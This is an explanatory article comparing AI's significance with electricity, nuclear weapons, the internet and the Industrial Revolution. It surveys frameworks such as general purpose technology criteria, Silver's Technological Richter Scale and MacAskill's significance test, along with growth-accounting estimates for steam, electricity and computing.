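# Comparing artificial intelligence with other transformative technologies and large social forces of the twenty-first century

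## What is compared when AI is ranked against other technologies

Company heads, politicians, economists and historians often explain how much artificial intelligence (AI) matters by comparing it with fire, steam, electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons, and sometimes with the Industrial Revolution or climate change. Many of them then draw conclusions about regulation, investment or research. AI here means computer systems that do work people associate with intelligence, such as writing, programming, recognising images and proving theorems. Since late 2022, most of the public argument has been about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

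In January 2020, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was one of the most profound things humanity is working on. He added a much-quoted comparison, "It's more profound than fire or electricity" (Bloomberg News, *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire*, 2020). Five years later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took what looks like the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is important but "normal", as electricity and the internet were, and that its large economic effects will take decades.

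Pichai and Narayanan differ only modestly on how transformative AI could be. Pichai ranks AI above electricity, while Narayanan said in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that it may prove transformative on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. He objected only to the idea that this could happen within a year or two. Pichai gave no date, so they may not disagree about speed either.

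### Four claims in one sentence

"AI is bigger than electricity" can be a claim about the record, meaning that AI has already changed the world more than electricity has. That is plainly false in 2026, since switching off the world's electricity would kill very large numbers of people and switching off its chatbots would not. It can also be a forecast that AI will overtake electricity by some date. The date matters because people would need to prepare differently for 2035 than for 2135. It can be a claim about potential, meaning the most that AI could ever do, which is very hard to refute because its defenders can always blame a disappointing record on the technology being unfinished. Or the speaker may be talking about priority, meaning how much attention, money or law AI deserves now.

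Priority does not follow from the other three. Electricity matters enormously, yet a government with one spare official might sensibly assign that person to something smaller, where one more official could change the outcome. A modest chance of a very large effect may also be enough to justify attention, even without a confident forecast.

Pichai has moved between these meanings over the years. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash, 2023) traces the comparison to a Google staff meeting in 2018. In the 2023 television interview that prompted the article, Pichai repeated it and said that the technology "one day will be" far more capable than anything seen before, which is a claim about potential, or a forecast without a date. At Davos he emphasized priority, saying that the biggest risk with AI may be failing to work on it, according to the World Economic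 Forum article *This is the biggest risk we face with AI* (Harris, 2020).

By February 2026 Pichai had narrowed the comparison, dropping fire and calling AI "the biggest platform shift of a lifetime", as the Hindustan Times' *Improve lives at a once in a generation scale* (2026) reported from a summit in India. In the industry, a platform shift is a change in the kind of computing that other products run on, such as the move from desktop computers to smartphones. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, set a similar limit in October 2026, calling AI the "most consequential change" to the global economy in Warsh's lifetime, according to Digital Journal's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). Warsh was born in 1970, so the claim covers the personal computer and the internet but not steam or the arrival of electric power.

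President Donald Trump went much further in November 2026, calling AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" in remarks to reporters that also urged faster approval of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on (NDTV Profit, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*, 2026). The ranking adds little to his argument for faster approval. His reason was that companies would otherwise put the buildings in other countries, and that reason would be as strong or as weak for a much smaller technology. Someone else could accept the same ranking and conclude that such a big technology needs stricter permits.

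Narayanan and Kapoor are more explicit than most about what they are claiming. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI, which are claims about record, forecast and priority respectively. They write that they do not know what comes beyond the world they describe. To contradict their prediction, a critic therefore has to argue that AI will soon do far more, not just that it could in principle.

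### Single technologies, whole revolutions and other forces

AI is also compared with things of different scope. Electricity and nuclear weapons are each, loosely, one technology. The agricultural revolution, in which hunter-gatherers became settled farmers, and the Industrial Revolution, which brought mechanised manufacturing, each involved many technologies. Ranking AI against the Industrial Revolution therefore means comparing it with their combined effect. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) reviewed the historical literature and found no clear evidence, and no consensus, that any single technology has ever brought about change on that scale by itself. The steam engine is the obvious candidate, but scholars do not agree on how much it mattered alone.

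Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe AI as arguably a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. That seems fair if other technologies are counted the same way. If we credit AI with every drug and robot it helps to design, we should also credit electricity with the telephone, the computer and, eventually, AI.

Anyone ranking AI must also decide whether to list it separately or as part of a broader transformation, and that choice affects its rank before anything is measured. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on a scheme by Robert Ayres that divides the period since 1770 into five technological transformations. The latest, the merging of computers and telecommunications, began around 1980, has no end date and could include AI. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary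 Fund's magazine, judges instead that AI is probably a distinct general purpose technology, one that spreads very widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it.

Revolutions are named in hindsight. Earlier societies had bursts of prosperity that faded. Historians single out the Industrial Revolution because the growth that began with it has continued to the present, which nobody in 1790 could have known would happen. AI is still developing, so comparing it with the Industrial Revolution means comparing a forecast of AI's effects with a record of what industrialization did.

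Climate change and population decline are not technologies, because nobody invents them for a purpose and no firm decides to adopt them. People can still compare their size with AI's on a common scale, such as income or lives lost, but often they are comparing something other than size. At Davos Pichai also said that AI is "no different from the climate". According to Bloomberg News, his point was that no country can make AI safe alone, so countries need agreements like the Paris climate accord. This is a claim about the structure of the problem. It could be right even if AI did a tenth as much harm as climate change, and someone who thinks AI is the greater danger might still doubt that an emissions treaty is a good model for it.

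### Size, breadth, speed and direction

Two individual technologies can still rank in either order, depending on the measure. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish the breadth of a change from its magnitude, which they call extremity, and they illustrate breadth with electricity and nuclear weapons. Electricity changed almost every part of life. Nuclear technology changed a few areas, chiefly war and energy supply, but it permanently changed the calculations behind war between great powers. Electricity ranks far higher on breadth, but nuclear weapons rank far higher if size means the most that a technology could do in a single day.

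Ranking technologies by how quickly they take effect gives another order. The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in July 1945 and destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons the following month. Electricity took almost 40 years to raise factory productivity noticeably, according to *«Пузырь ИИ может лопнуть, а фундамент останется»* ("The AI bubble may burst, but the foundation will remain"), a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the work arranged as before, and the real gain came only after they reorganised production. Speed matters separately from the total effect because a change spread over 40 years, unlike the same change in four, gives one generation of workers time to retire and another time to train for different jobs.

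Technologies also differ in whether their effects are good or bad. "Profound" covers both, as Pichai partly acknowledged in 2018 when he said of fire that "it kills people, too". Most people would say electricity has done more good than harm. Whether nuclear weapons have is disputed, since they killed well over a hundred thousand people in 1945 and may have prevented wars since. Subtracting the harms from the benefits can also mislead, because a technology with huge amounts of both may have the same small total as one that had little effect.

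People who compare AI to electricity are usually talking about how broad its effects are, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons are usually talking about how bad the worst case could be. The two comparisons do not necessarily conflict, because AI could rank high on both measures.

### Productivity, diffusion and the counterfactual

Economists mostly judge a technology's size by its effect on productivity, which they measure in two main ways. The first, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it using real output, which is output adjusted for price changes. If a bakery makes 100 loaves in ten hours of work, then buys a larger oven and makes 150 in the same time, its labour productivity rises by half, even though the bakers may be no better at baking. The second, total factor productivity, takes the oven into account by dividing output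 by all the inputs combined, including machines and buildings as well as labour.

The two fit together in a formula that goes back to the economist Robert Solow and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses:

growth of labour productivity = (capital's share of total cost × growth of capital per hour worked) + growth of total factor productivity

Suppose capital makes up a third of costs and capital per hour grows by 3% a year, while labour productivity grows by 2%. The extra capital explains one percentage point of that 2% (a third of three), and economists attribute the other to total factor productivity. They call this second part the residual because they find it by subtraction. It includes the effects of new technology and of anything else the statisticians could not count, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes includes workers' education, experience and skill.

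The distinction matters for AI because data centres are capital, so building many of them can raise labour productivity even if methods of production don't improve. A better method that runs on the same machines raises total factor productivity. Nuclear weapons would rank near the bottom on either measure because their importance lies almost entirely outside the output statistics.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries after its invention. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam early were a small part of the economy. For example, an invention that doubles output per hour in an industry making up 2% of the economy raises the total by about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits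 and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. However, past diffusion may be a poor guide to AI's pace. Kishtainy notes that computing raised productivity faster than steam had, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could match electricity's effect in a much shorter time because it runs on information technology already in place.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology. Electricity's effect is the difference between the actual world and one in which engineers had kept improving gas lamps and steam engines, which is smaller than the value of everything that runs on electricity. Nobody can observe that other world, so estimates of a technology's effect depend on assumptions about how good the substitutes would have been. For nuclear weapons, the estimate would require knowing how many wars would have happened after 1945 without them.

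### AI in December 2026

AI is already used and funded on a very large scale. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, about 50% more than a year earlier, though only about 8.5% of them pay. In October 2026, AI revenues were running at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the level of October 2025. Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft in the first nine months of 2026 came to 2.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). That is a much larger share than went to the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs), the Apollo moon programme or the broadband boom that peaked in 2000. Only the railway boom after the American Civil War is arguably comparable.

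Some of that money goes abroad, though most stays in the United States. More importantly, this ranking measures only cost. The Manhattan Project was cheap by the same standard, but few people would call the atomic bomb unimportant. Part of the boom may also be replacing other investment, since investment in American start-ups outside AI has stagnated and some of those companies complain that they struggle to raise money.

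The effects of AI are harder to judge. *Understanding AI* reports that AI has already had a big impact on mathematics, physics and cybersecurity, but also reports signs that AI companies are gaining fewer new business customers. In a sample of 85,000 customers of the payments company Ramp, the share paying for services from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was 45% and had barely grown since July, although existing customers were spending far more. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended work such as research.

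Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) uses the same data to show that growth has been 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Compounded over nearly seven years, the difference leaves output per hour about 5% above the old trend. Not all of that gain can be credited to AI, because the faster period began three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes a pandemic. The old trend is also only a rough guess at what would have happened otherwise. In December 2025, Kishtainy judged AI's contribution up to then to be modest.

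### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic history of steam, electricity and computing | The record of the technologies AI has to beat | Whether AI will follow the same course |
| Data on AI's spread and productivity effects | AI's own record | The future, and what would have happened without AI |
| Growth models | AI's potential, and forecasts where the modeller supplies dates | Whether the assumptions hold |
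| Base rates, meaning how often similar claims came true before | Forecasts | Whether AI belongs with the past cases |
| Surveys of experts, forecasters and the public | Forecasts | Whether the respondents are in a position to know |
| Estimates of catastrophic risk | Potential harm, and through it priority | How far to trust a probability for something that has never happened |
| Past cases of governing technology | What to do, once AI has priority | Whether AI shares the features that made a policy work |

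If Crafts is right about steam, a British statistician with perfect data in 1820 would have found that it had added little to the country's growth. That finding would have been accurate, but a very bad forecast of steam's later effects. A theorist at the time who modelled an economy full of steam engines might have judged their potential correctly without knowing when it would be realised. Surveys and base rates can help with dates, but they depend on people's judgement about which past cases AI resembles. Even if every forecast were correct, people would still have to make a value judgement about how much extra income is worth a given chance of catastrophe.

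## Definitions and scales for judging how transformative a technology is

Economists, AI researchers, a forecaster and a philosopher have each proposed a precise way to judge how much a technology matters. They had different purposes, so their tests can give different results for the same technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, fail one test outright and come near the top of another.

### General purpose technologies

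The term "general purpose technology" comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who defined such technologies by their wide use, continuing improvement and "innovational complementarity." The last property means that the technology makes research more productive in the sectors that use it, and that innovation in those sectors in turn encourages improvements to the technology. Better chips make it worthwhile to design smartphones, and smartphone sales then pay for research into better chips. Neither the chip maker nor the phone maker collects the full benefit of its own inventions, so both tend to do less research than would be best for the economy.

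Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar reworked the definition of a general purpose technology in their 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*. In their version, the technology initially has much scope for improvement. Eventually people use it widely and for many purposes, and it has many spillover effects, meaning effects beyond its immediate use. They counted 24 such technologies in history, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list includes bronze, writing, printing, electricity, the internet and ways of organising work, such as the factory system, but not nuclear weapons. Other scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electrification and, more doubtfully, information and communications technology. So someone who calls AI the next general purpose technology may be comparing it to steam and electricity, or to lean production,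 a Japanese method of manufacturing with little stock and waste, which is also among the 24.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, later spelled out six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, and the chips go into better computers.
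2. It makes many further inventions possible or affordable, as electricity did for the computer.
3. Some of those inventions change the structure of the economy, and often politics and society too. Putting an electric motor on each machine helped to make Ford's assembly line possible, the assembly line made family cars cheap, and the cars helped create the suburb.
4. It has no close substitutes in most of its applications. Semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone after a fashion, but nothing could replace electricity in a computer.
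5. It has many applications, or a single one that most of the economy needs, such as rail transport.
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and improves.

The definition includes technologies with a single widespread use so that it covers transport. The three-masted sailing ship mainly moved things across oceans, but it opened up global trade, which made marine insurance and joint-stock companies worth developing.

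Economic historians have complained that the category is loose. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships were on the list when screws were not, since almost every mechanical device needs screws. Alexander Field (2011) disputed the link between generality and importance. He pointed out that the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, had one purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect.

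Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen does not qualify because it has plenty of close substitutes, and that their theory allows a single-purpose invention to matter a great deal. The argument about substitutes works for the pen but is weaker for the screw, which they dismiss on the same ground without going through its uses. Nails and glue can replace screws in a bookshelf but not in a precision lathe. They also say that the boundary is a matter of degree, like the one between capital-intensive and labour-intensive industries. That seems right, but it makes the label a poor basis for fine rankings.

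Field also objected on historical grounds that some authors had picked out the dynamo, an early electrical generator, as the decisive invention in electric power, when in his view the steam turbine made commercial power possible. Bekar and colleagues answer that the technology of electricity is the evolving knowledge of how to generate and distribute current, rather than any single machine. The dynamo, the alternator and the transformer all contributed to that knowledge. Under this definition, nobody can say exactly when a general purpose technology begins. The electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but any date in that range is arguable. Some candidates never become general purpose technologies. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, had much of the potential, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread.

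Economists also disagree about whether a general purpose technology must, by definition, affect the whole economy. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau included a "protracted aggregate impact" in their 2005 definition. Bekar and colleagues leave it out, citing the laser, which is used in shops, hospitals and observatories but fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it. Electricity is another reason to leave it out. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that the spread of electrical power in the early twentieth century brought no general productivity boost and that gains varied widely. If the definition required such a boost, electricity might qualify as a general purpose technology in some countries but not others. If the definition doesn't require one, showing that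 AI is a general purpose technology does not show that it will raise growth.

In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They used an index of how evenly a patent's later citations spread across industries. Such indexes usually square each industry's share of the citations, add the squares and subtract the total from 1. A patent scores 0 if all its citations come from one industry, and 0.75 if they come equally from four. Electrical patents were less general than chemical ones and also drew fewer citations, so Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

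Bekar and colleagues have a good answer to this. Someone patenting a vacuum cleaner does not cite electricity, and many of the changes factory owners made when they rearranged their machines around electric motors were never patentable. The data also left out computers and communications. Bekar and colleagues also argue that evidence can prove that something is a general purpose technology but can hardly ever prove that it is not, because further research might find the missing characteristics. That protects the concept from counterexamples, but it also makes the claim that AI qualifies less informative.

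### Inventions that speed up invention

A technology can also matter because it makes research more productive. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. If a new lamp raises output per hour by 5% over ten years, growth is about half a percentage point a year higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate, although output per hour stays 5% higher permanently.

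The dynamo stands for general purpose technologies, which sustain growth for longer because they keep improving and prompting new inventions. The microscope stands for what economists call inventions in the method of invention, which lower the cost of research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), sort these inventions by whether they improve observation, analysis, communication or the organisation of research. Microscopes and telescopes improved observation, while the printing press improved communication. Such inventions may not raise growth permanently, because discoveries may get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

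In Kishtainy's account, general purpose technologies often involve a new method of invention. Baily and colleagues treat the two as separate, which seems more useful because some tools for invention, such as the microscope, were needed in few offices and factories. They see suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is both a general purpose technology and a new method of invention.

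Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, gives the method of invention a much larger role. He sees the essence of the first Industrial Revolution as a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. If AI does the same for research and development, he thinks it may be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution. On this criterion, AI's effect on laboratories could matter more than its effect on all other workplaces, even though laboratories employ few people.

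### Long waves

Another tradition ranks periods instead of inventions. In the 1920s and 1930s Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter described "long waves", extended periods of rapid growth that Schumpeter attributed to clusters of innovations. Robert Ayres's five technological transformations belong to the same tradition, and Carlota Perez calls such periods technological revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone combine their work with the list in *Economic Transformations*:

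| Period | Transformation | General purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | From water power to large-scale use of coal | Steam power |
| 1825–1850 | Steam power in textiles and railways | Factories, railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones and motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
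| From 1980 | Merging of computers and telecommunications | Computer, internet |

Ayres equates the first two periods with the first Industrial Revolution, and possibly the third with the second Industrial Revolution. The boundaries are rough. Ford's moving assembly line dates from 1913, which falls in a gap between waves, and Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electricity era from 1894 to 1930, mostly after the wave the table assigns electricity to.

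A deeper problem with a scheme of successive eras is that it implies each technology gives way to the next. Carlaw and Lipsey, in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, model an economy that always has several general purpose technologies in use. They sort these into classes, such as materials, power sources, transport, information technology and forms of organisation. Technologies in the same class typically compete, as electricity did with steam, while those in different classes often help each other. In their model, a new technology arrives every 35 years on average and takes 130 years to complete 90% of its spread. These numbers are assumptions chosen to match known facts about growth, not measurements of how fast technologies spread. With values close to these, three or four technologies would always be spreading at once, and nobody could tell from a given decade's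 growth which of them was responsible.

### Transformative AI and the three levels

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as potential future AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Whether a system qualifies depends on its effects, not on how intelligent it is or whether it thinks like a human. But his wording doesn't specify what makes a transition comparable. A 2018 definition by Allan Dafoe, which refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", similarly doesn't specify what counts as radical.

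Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a vocabulary that would also cover lesser changes. All three of their levels require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available. Both electricity and nuclear weapons have brought about change of this kind. The levels then differ in breadth and extremity:

- Narrowly transformative technology changes one domain irreversibly, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
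- Transformative technology changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign is a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative technology does that and also drastically changes the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that had seemed irreversible. The examples are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

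Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years to show how high the top level is. Both lines turn sharply upwards at the Industrial Revolution.

The bottom level sets no minimum size for a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent and which hardly anyone now expects to replace. It changed typing in a practically irreversible way, so under a literal reading of the definition it might belong at the same level as nuclear weapons. They also set aside cases in which breadth and extremity differ, so a change that is extreme but narrow has no obvious level.

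The levels also classify AI by its potential, since nobody can be certain of its effects in advance, but classify the historical examples by their actual effects. Nuclear weapons are on the bottom level because they have so far mainly changed war and diplomacy. A large nuclear war would affect most aspects of life and lower every measure of human progress, so nuclear weapons could arguably belong on the top level if they were also classified by their potential.

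Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no technology that had clearly reached the top level alone, but they think that plant domestication started the agricultural revolution and steam power started the industrial one. The claim about steam is contested. According to Mokyr, *Economic Transformations* treats steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1830. If the historical pattern holds, AI would need other technologies to bring about change on that scale, unless "AI" already refers to a cluster of technologies.

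AI may well be a general purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues allow the term to cover a "closely related group of technologies", and they count electricity as one. They also distinguish technologies from general purpose principles, such as the mechanical advantage that explains why a lever works. Machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in data, could be called a principle, and chatbots, robot controllers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins could be called separate technologies that use it. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* instead describes AI as a "large technical system", a term that historians apply to systems such as power grids, including their machines, companies and rules.

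### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver offered a single number in the book *On the Edge* (2024). *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the scale at length. It starts at 1 with a half-formed thought in the shower, and at 5 it reaches commercially successful products that are important in their category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. The upper half is the part that people use:

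| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year, with some effects beyond its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
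| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking control from humans, or another "technological singularity" |

Silver calls nuclear weapons "something of an odd case". Their effect on daily life is not obvious to someone in a superpower, though someone in Ukraine might feel differently. Silver gives them a 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, and the rating reflects expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a war that kills four billion people counts as 40 million deaths. This is reasonable, but Silver makes no such argument for fire or the printing press, which are on the same level for what they have already done. Biotechnology might also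 rate higher if the scale counted its worst possible misuse.

Silver's scale is supposed to be logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so that each whole step is a tenfold increase in effect and inventions become about ten times rarer. One step up the earthquake scale means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy, but Silver names no unit for a technology's effect. Nobody can check whether electricity had ten times the effect of social media without knowing whether to count money, lives or hours. The scale does provide a rough measure of rarity, since its descriptions run from technology of the year to technology of the decade and the century. It therefore works tolerably as a ranking, but its scores are less precise than their decimals suggest.

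Silver's placement of blockchain, the shared record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, shows how much this matters. Silver puts it in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, which thezvi thinks makes no sense. Thezvi compares the chatbot Claude's estimate that microwaves have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion with the total market value of cryptocurrencies, about $2 trillion. If those dollars were the unit, blockchain would come about a third of a level below the microwave, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 divided by 4.5 is roughly −0.35. But an asset's market price and the value of saved time are different kinds of quantity, and a chatbot's estimate is weak evidence. In thezvi's online polls, blockchain lost heavily to several of Silver's 6s, while electricity easily beat the internet and cars, which Silver also puts at level 8. The voters were hardly a representative sample, but their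 answers suggest that a single level can contain very large differences. Surveys of experts have since adopted the scale, so their results have the same problems.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

The philosopher William MacAskill's test, from *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is for judging how much an event or action matters over the very long run. Significance is how much better or worse the resulting state of affairs makes the world while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depended on the event, so it is low if the same thing would soon have happened anyway. MacAskill multiplies them:

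long-run importance = significance × persistence × contingency

An invention that makes the world better by 10 units a year for 1,000 years adds 10,000 units in total. If someone else would have invented it 20 years later, the original inventor made a difference for only 20 of those years, so contingency is 2%, and multiplying the total by contingency gives 200 units.

This can change a ranking completely. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the telephone hardly depended on either of them, however much it mattered. The QWERTY layout has lasted well over a century and could easily have been different, but it makes little difference to anyone's life. Persistence resembles Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's irreversibility. Contingency has no counterpart in the other criteria, which would rank a technology the same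 whether it was inevitable or an accident.

The test is hard to apply to "AI" or "electricity" because a technology is not one event. Several people were close to a practical light bulb in the 1870s, so electric lighting would have come without Thomas Edison, though perhaps at a different time and with networks laid out differently. The same is probably true of AI. Many companies and several countries are working on it, so no single one decides whether it exists, but they may still decide how safe it is or who controls it.

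### Four technologies under every criterion

Unless stated otherwise, the verdicts on AI below cover its record up to December 2026. Like many of the other entries, they are open to reasonable dispute.

| Criterion | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Internet | Present-day AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose technology, three properties | Yes | No, too few uses | Yes | Probably, though still spreading |
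| General purpose technology, six characteristics | Yes | No | Yes | Not clearly, because many uses still have substitutes |
| Invention in the method of invention | Indirectly, by powering instruments and computers | No | Partly, through communication between researchers | Probably |
| Change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not alone | Not so far | Not alone | Not so far |
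| Three levels | Transformative | Narrowly transformative | Transformative | Narrowly transformative at most; higher on potential |
| Technological Richter Scale | 8 | 9 | 8 | About 7 |
| Significance | Very high | High, and extreme in a large war | High | Uncertain |
| Persistence | High | High | Probably high | Unknown |
| Contingency | Low for its existence | Moderate for its timing | Low for its existence, higher for its design | Low for its existence, higher for its form |

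The ranking of nuclear weapons changes the most from one scale to another. They fail both tests for general purpose technologies because those tests require use across the economy, and the main purpose of a nuclear arsenal is deterrence. Silver ranks them above electricity because of what would happen if someone used them. Someone who wants to know where productivity growth will come from can use the economists' tests and safely ignore Silver's ranking, and the reverse is true for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

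Electricity and the internet rank almost equally, even though the internet needs electricity to run and electricity was in use for about a century before the internet existed. Only the six characteristics reflect that dependence, because they include the later inventions that a technology makes possible. AI depends on both, so it ranks below them by that standard even if its own effects become larger.

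AI looks least transformative when judged by how hard it would be to replace. If all chatbots disappeared tomorrow, most of their users could go back to the search engines, software and colleagues they relied on in 2021, though they would lose some time. The same was once true of electric light, when buildings still had gas lamps. AI will become harder to replace as firms redesign their work around it and lose the staff and habits they would need to go back. It is already hard to replace for tasks that no team of people could do as fast, such as translating millions of web pages a day.

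AI's level of 7 is the least certain entry. In 2024 thezvi thought AI had not yet had as much effect as the technologies Silver rated 7, but would eventually reach at least 8 even without major model improvements, as people integrated existing models into their lives. AI now seems to meet Silver's description of a 7, a measurable effect on everyday life, given how many people use chatbots. An 8 would require disruption throughout society, which is still a forecast for most of the economy.

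## How much steam, electricity and computing added to economic growth

Economic historians have estimated how many percentage points a year steam, electricity and computing each added to economic growth. These estimates give some idea of how much AI would have to add to match those technologies. Many come from Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came late. Between 1760 and 1830, steam added surprisingly little to British growth, only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year.

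### Growth accounting step by step

Growth accounting divides economic growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity. It starts by assuming that a country's output (Y) depends on its capital (K) and labour (L) like this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

A is total factor productivity, and α is roughly the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes. When quantities multiply, their growth rates approximately add, so:

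growth of Y = growth of A + (α × growth of K) + ((1 − α) × growth of L)

Subtracting the growth of L from both sides gives Solow's formula for labour productivity again, this time per worker:

growth of labour productivity = (α × growth of capital per worker) + growth of A

Economists can't observe α directly, so they usually substitute capital's share of national income, the part that goes to profits rather than wages. This is reasonable if firms compete hard enough that each machine earns about what it adds to output.

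*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) applied the formula to Britain between 1780 and 1860. Labour productivity grew by 0.78% a year and capital's share was 40%. Capital per worker grew by about 0.55% a year, which explains 0.22 percentage points of that growth (40% of 0.55). The other 0.56 points are total factor productivity growth.

Total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, so any error in measuring output becomes an error in it. Older figures for Britain gave too much weight to the fast-growing cotton industry and implied that total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year between 1800 and 1830. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) uses newer output figures and puts the rate at 0.37%.

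### Isolating one technology

To find one technology's part in growth, Crafts adapted a method that the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used for computers. It adds up three things:

- **Capital deepening:** the share of national income earned by the technology's equipment, multiplied by the growth of that equipment per worker.
- **Progress in the sector that supplies the technology:** the sector's output as a share of GDP, multiplied by its total factor productivity growth.
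- **Spillovers:** productivity gains elsewhere that the first two parts miss, such as those from rearranging a factory.

Between 1830 and 1860, steam added 0.24 percentage points to Britain's annual economic growth, five-sixths of it from railways. Railway capital earned 0.9% of national income and grew by 16.2% a year, and multiplying the two gives 0.15 points. The railways' output was 1.4% of GDP and their total factor productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which gives another 0.05. Steam engines in factories and mines added the remaining 0.04, calculated by the same method.

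The 2002 estimates, in percentage points a year, are:

| Technology | Period | Capital deepening | Supplying sector | Spillovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.003 | Not estimated | 0.007 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.008 | 0.00 | Not estimated | 0.008 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Not estimated | 0.24 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
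| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.44 | 0.17 | Not estimated | 0.61 |
| Information technology, United States | 1991–95 | 0.51 | 0.23 | Not estimated | 0.74 |
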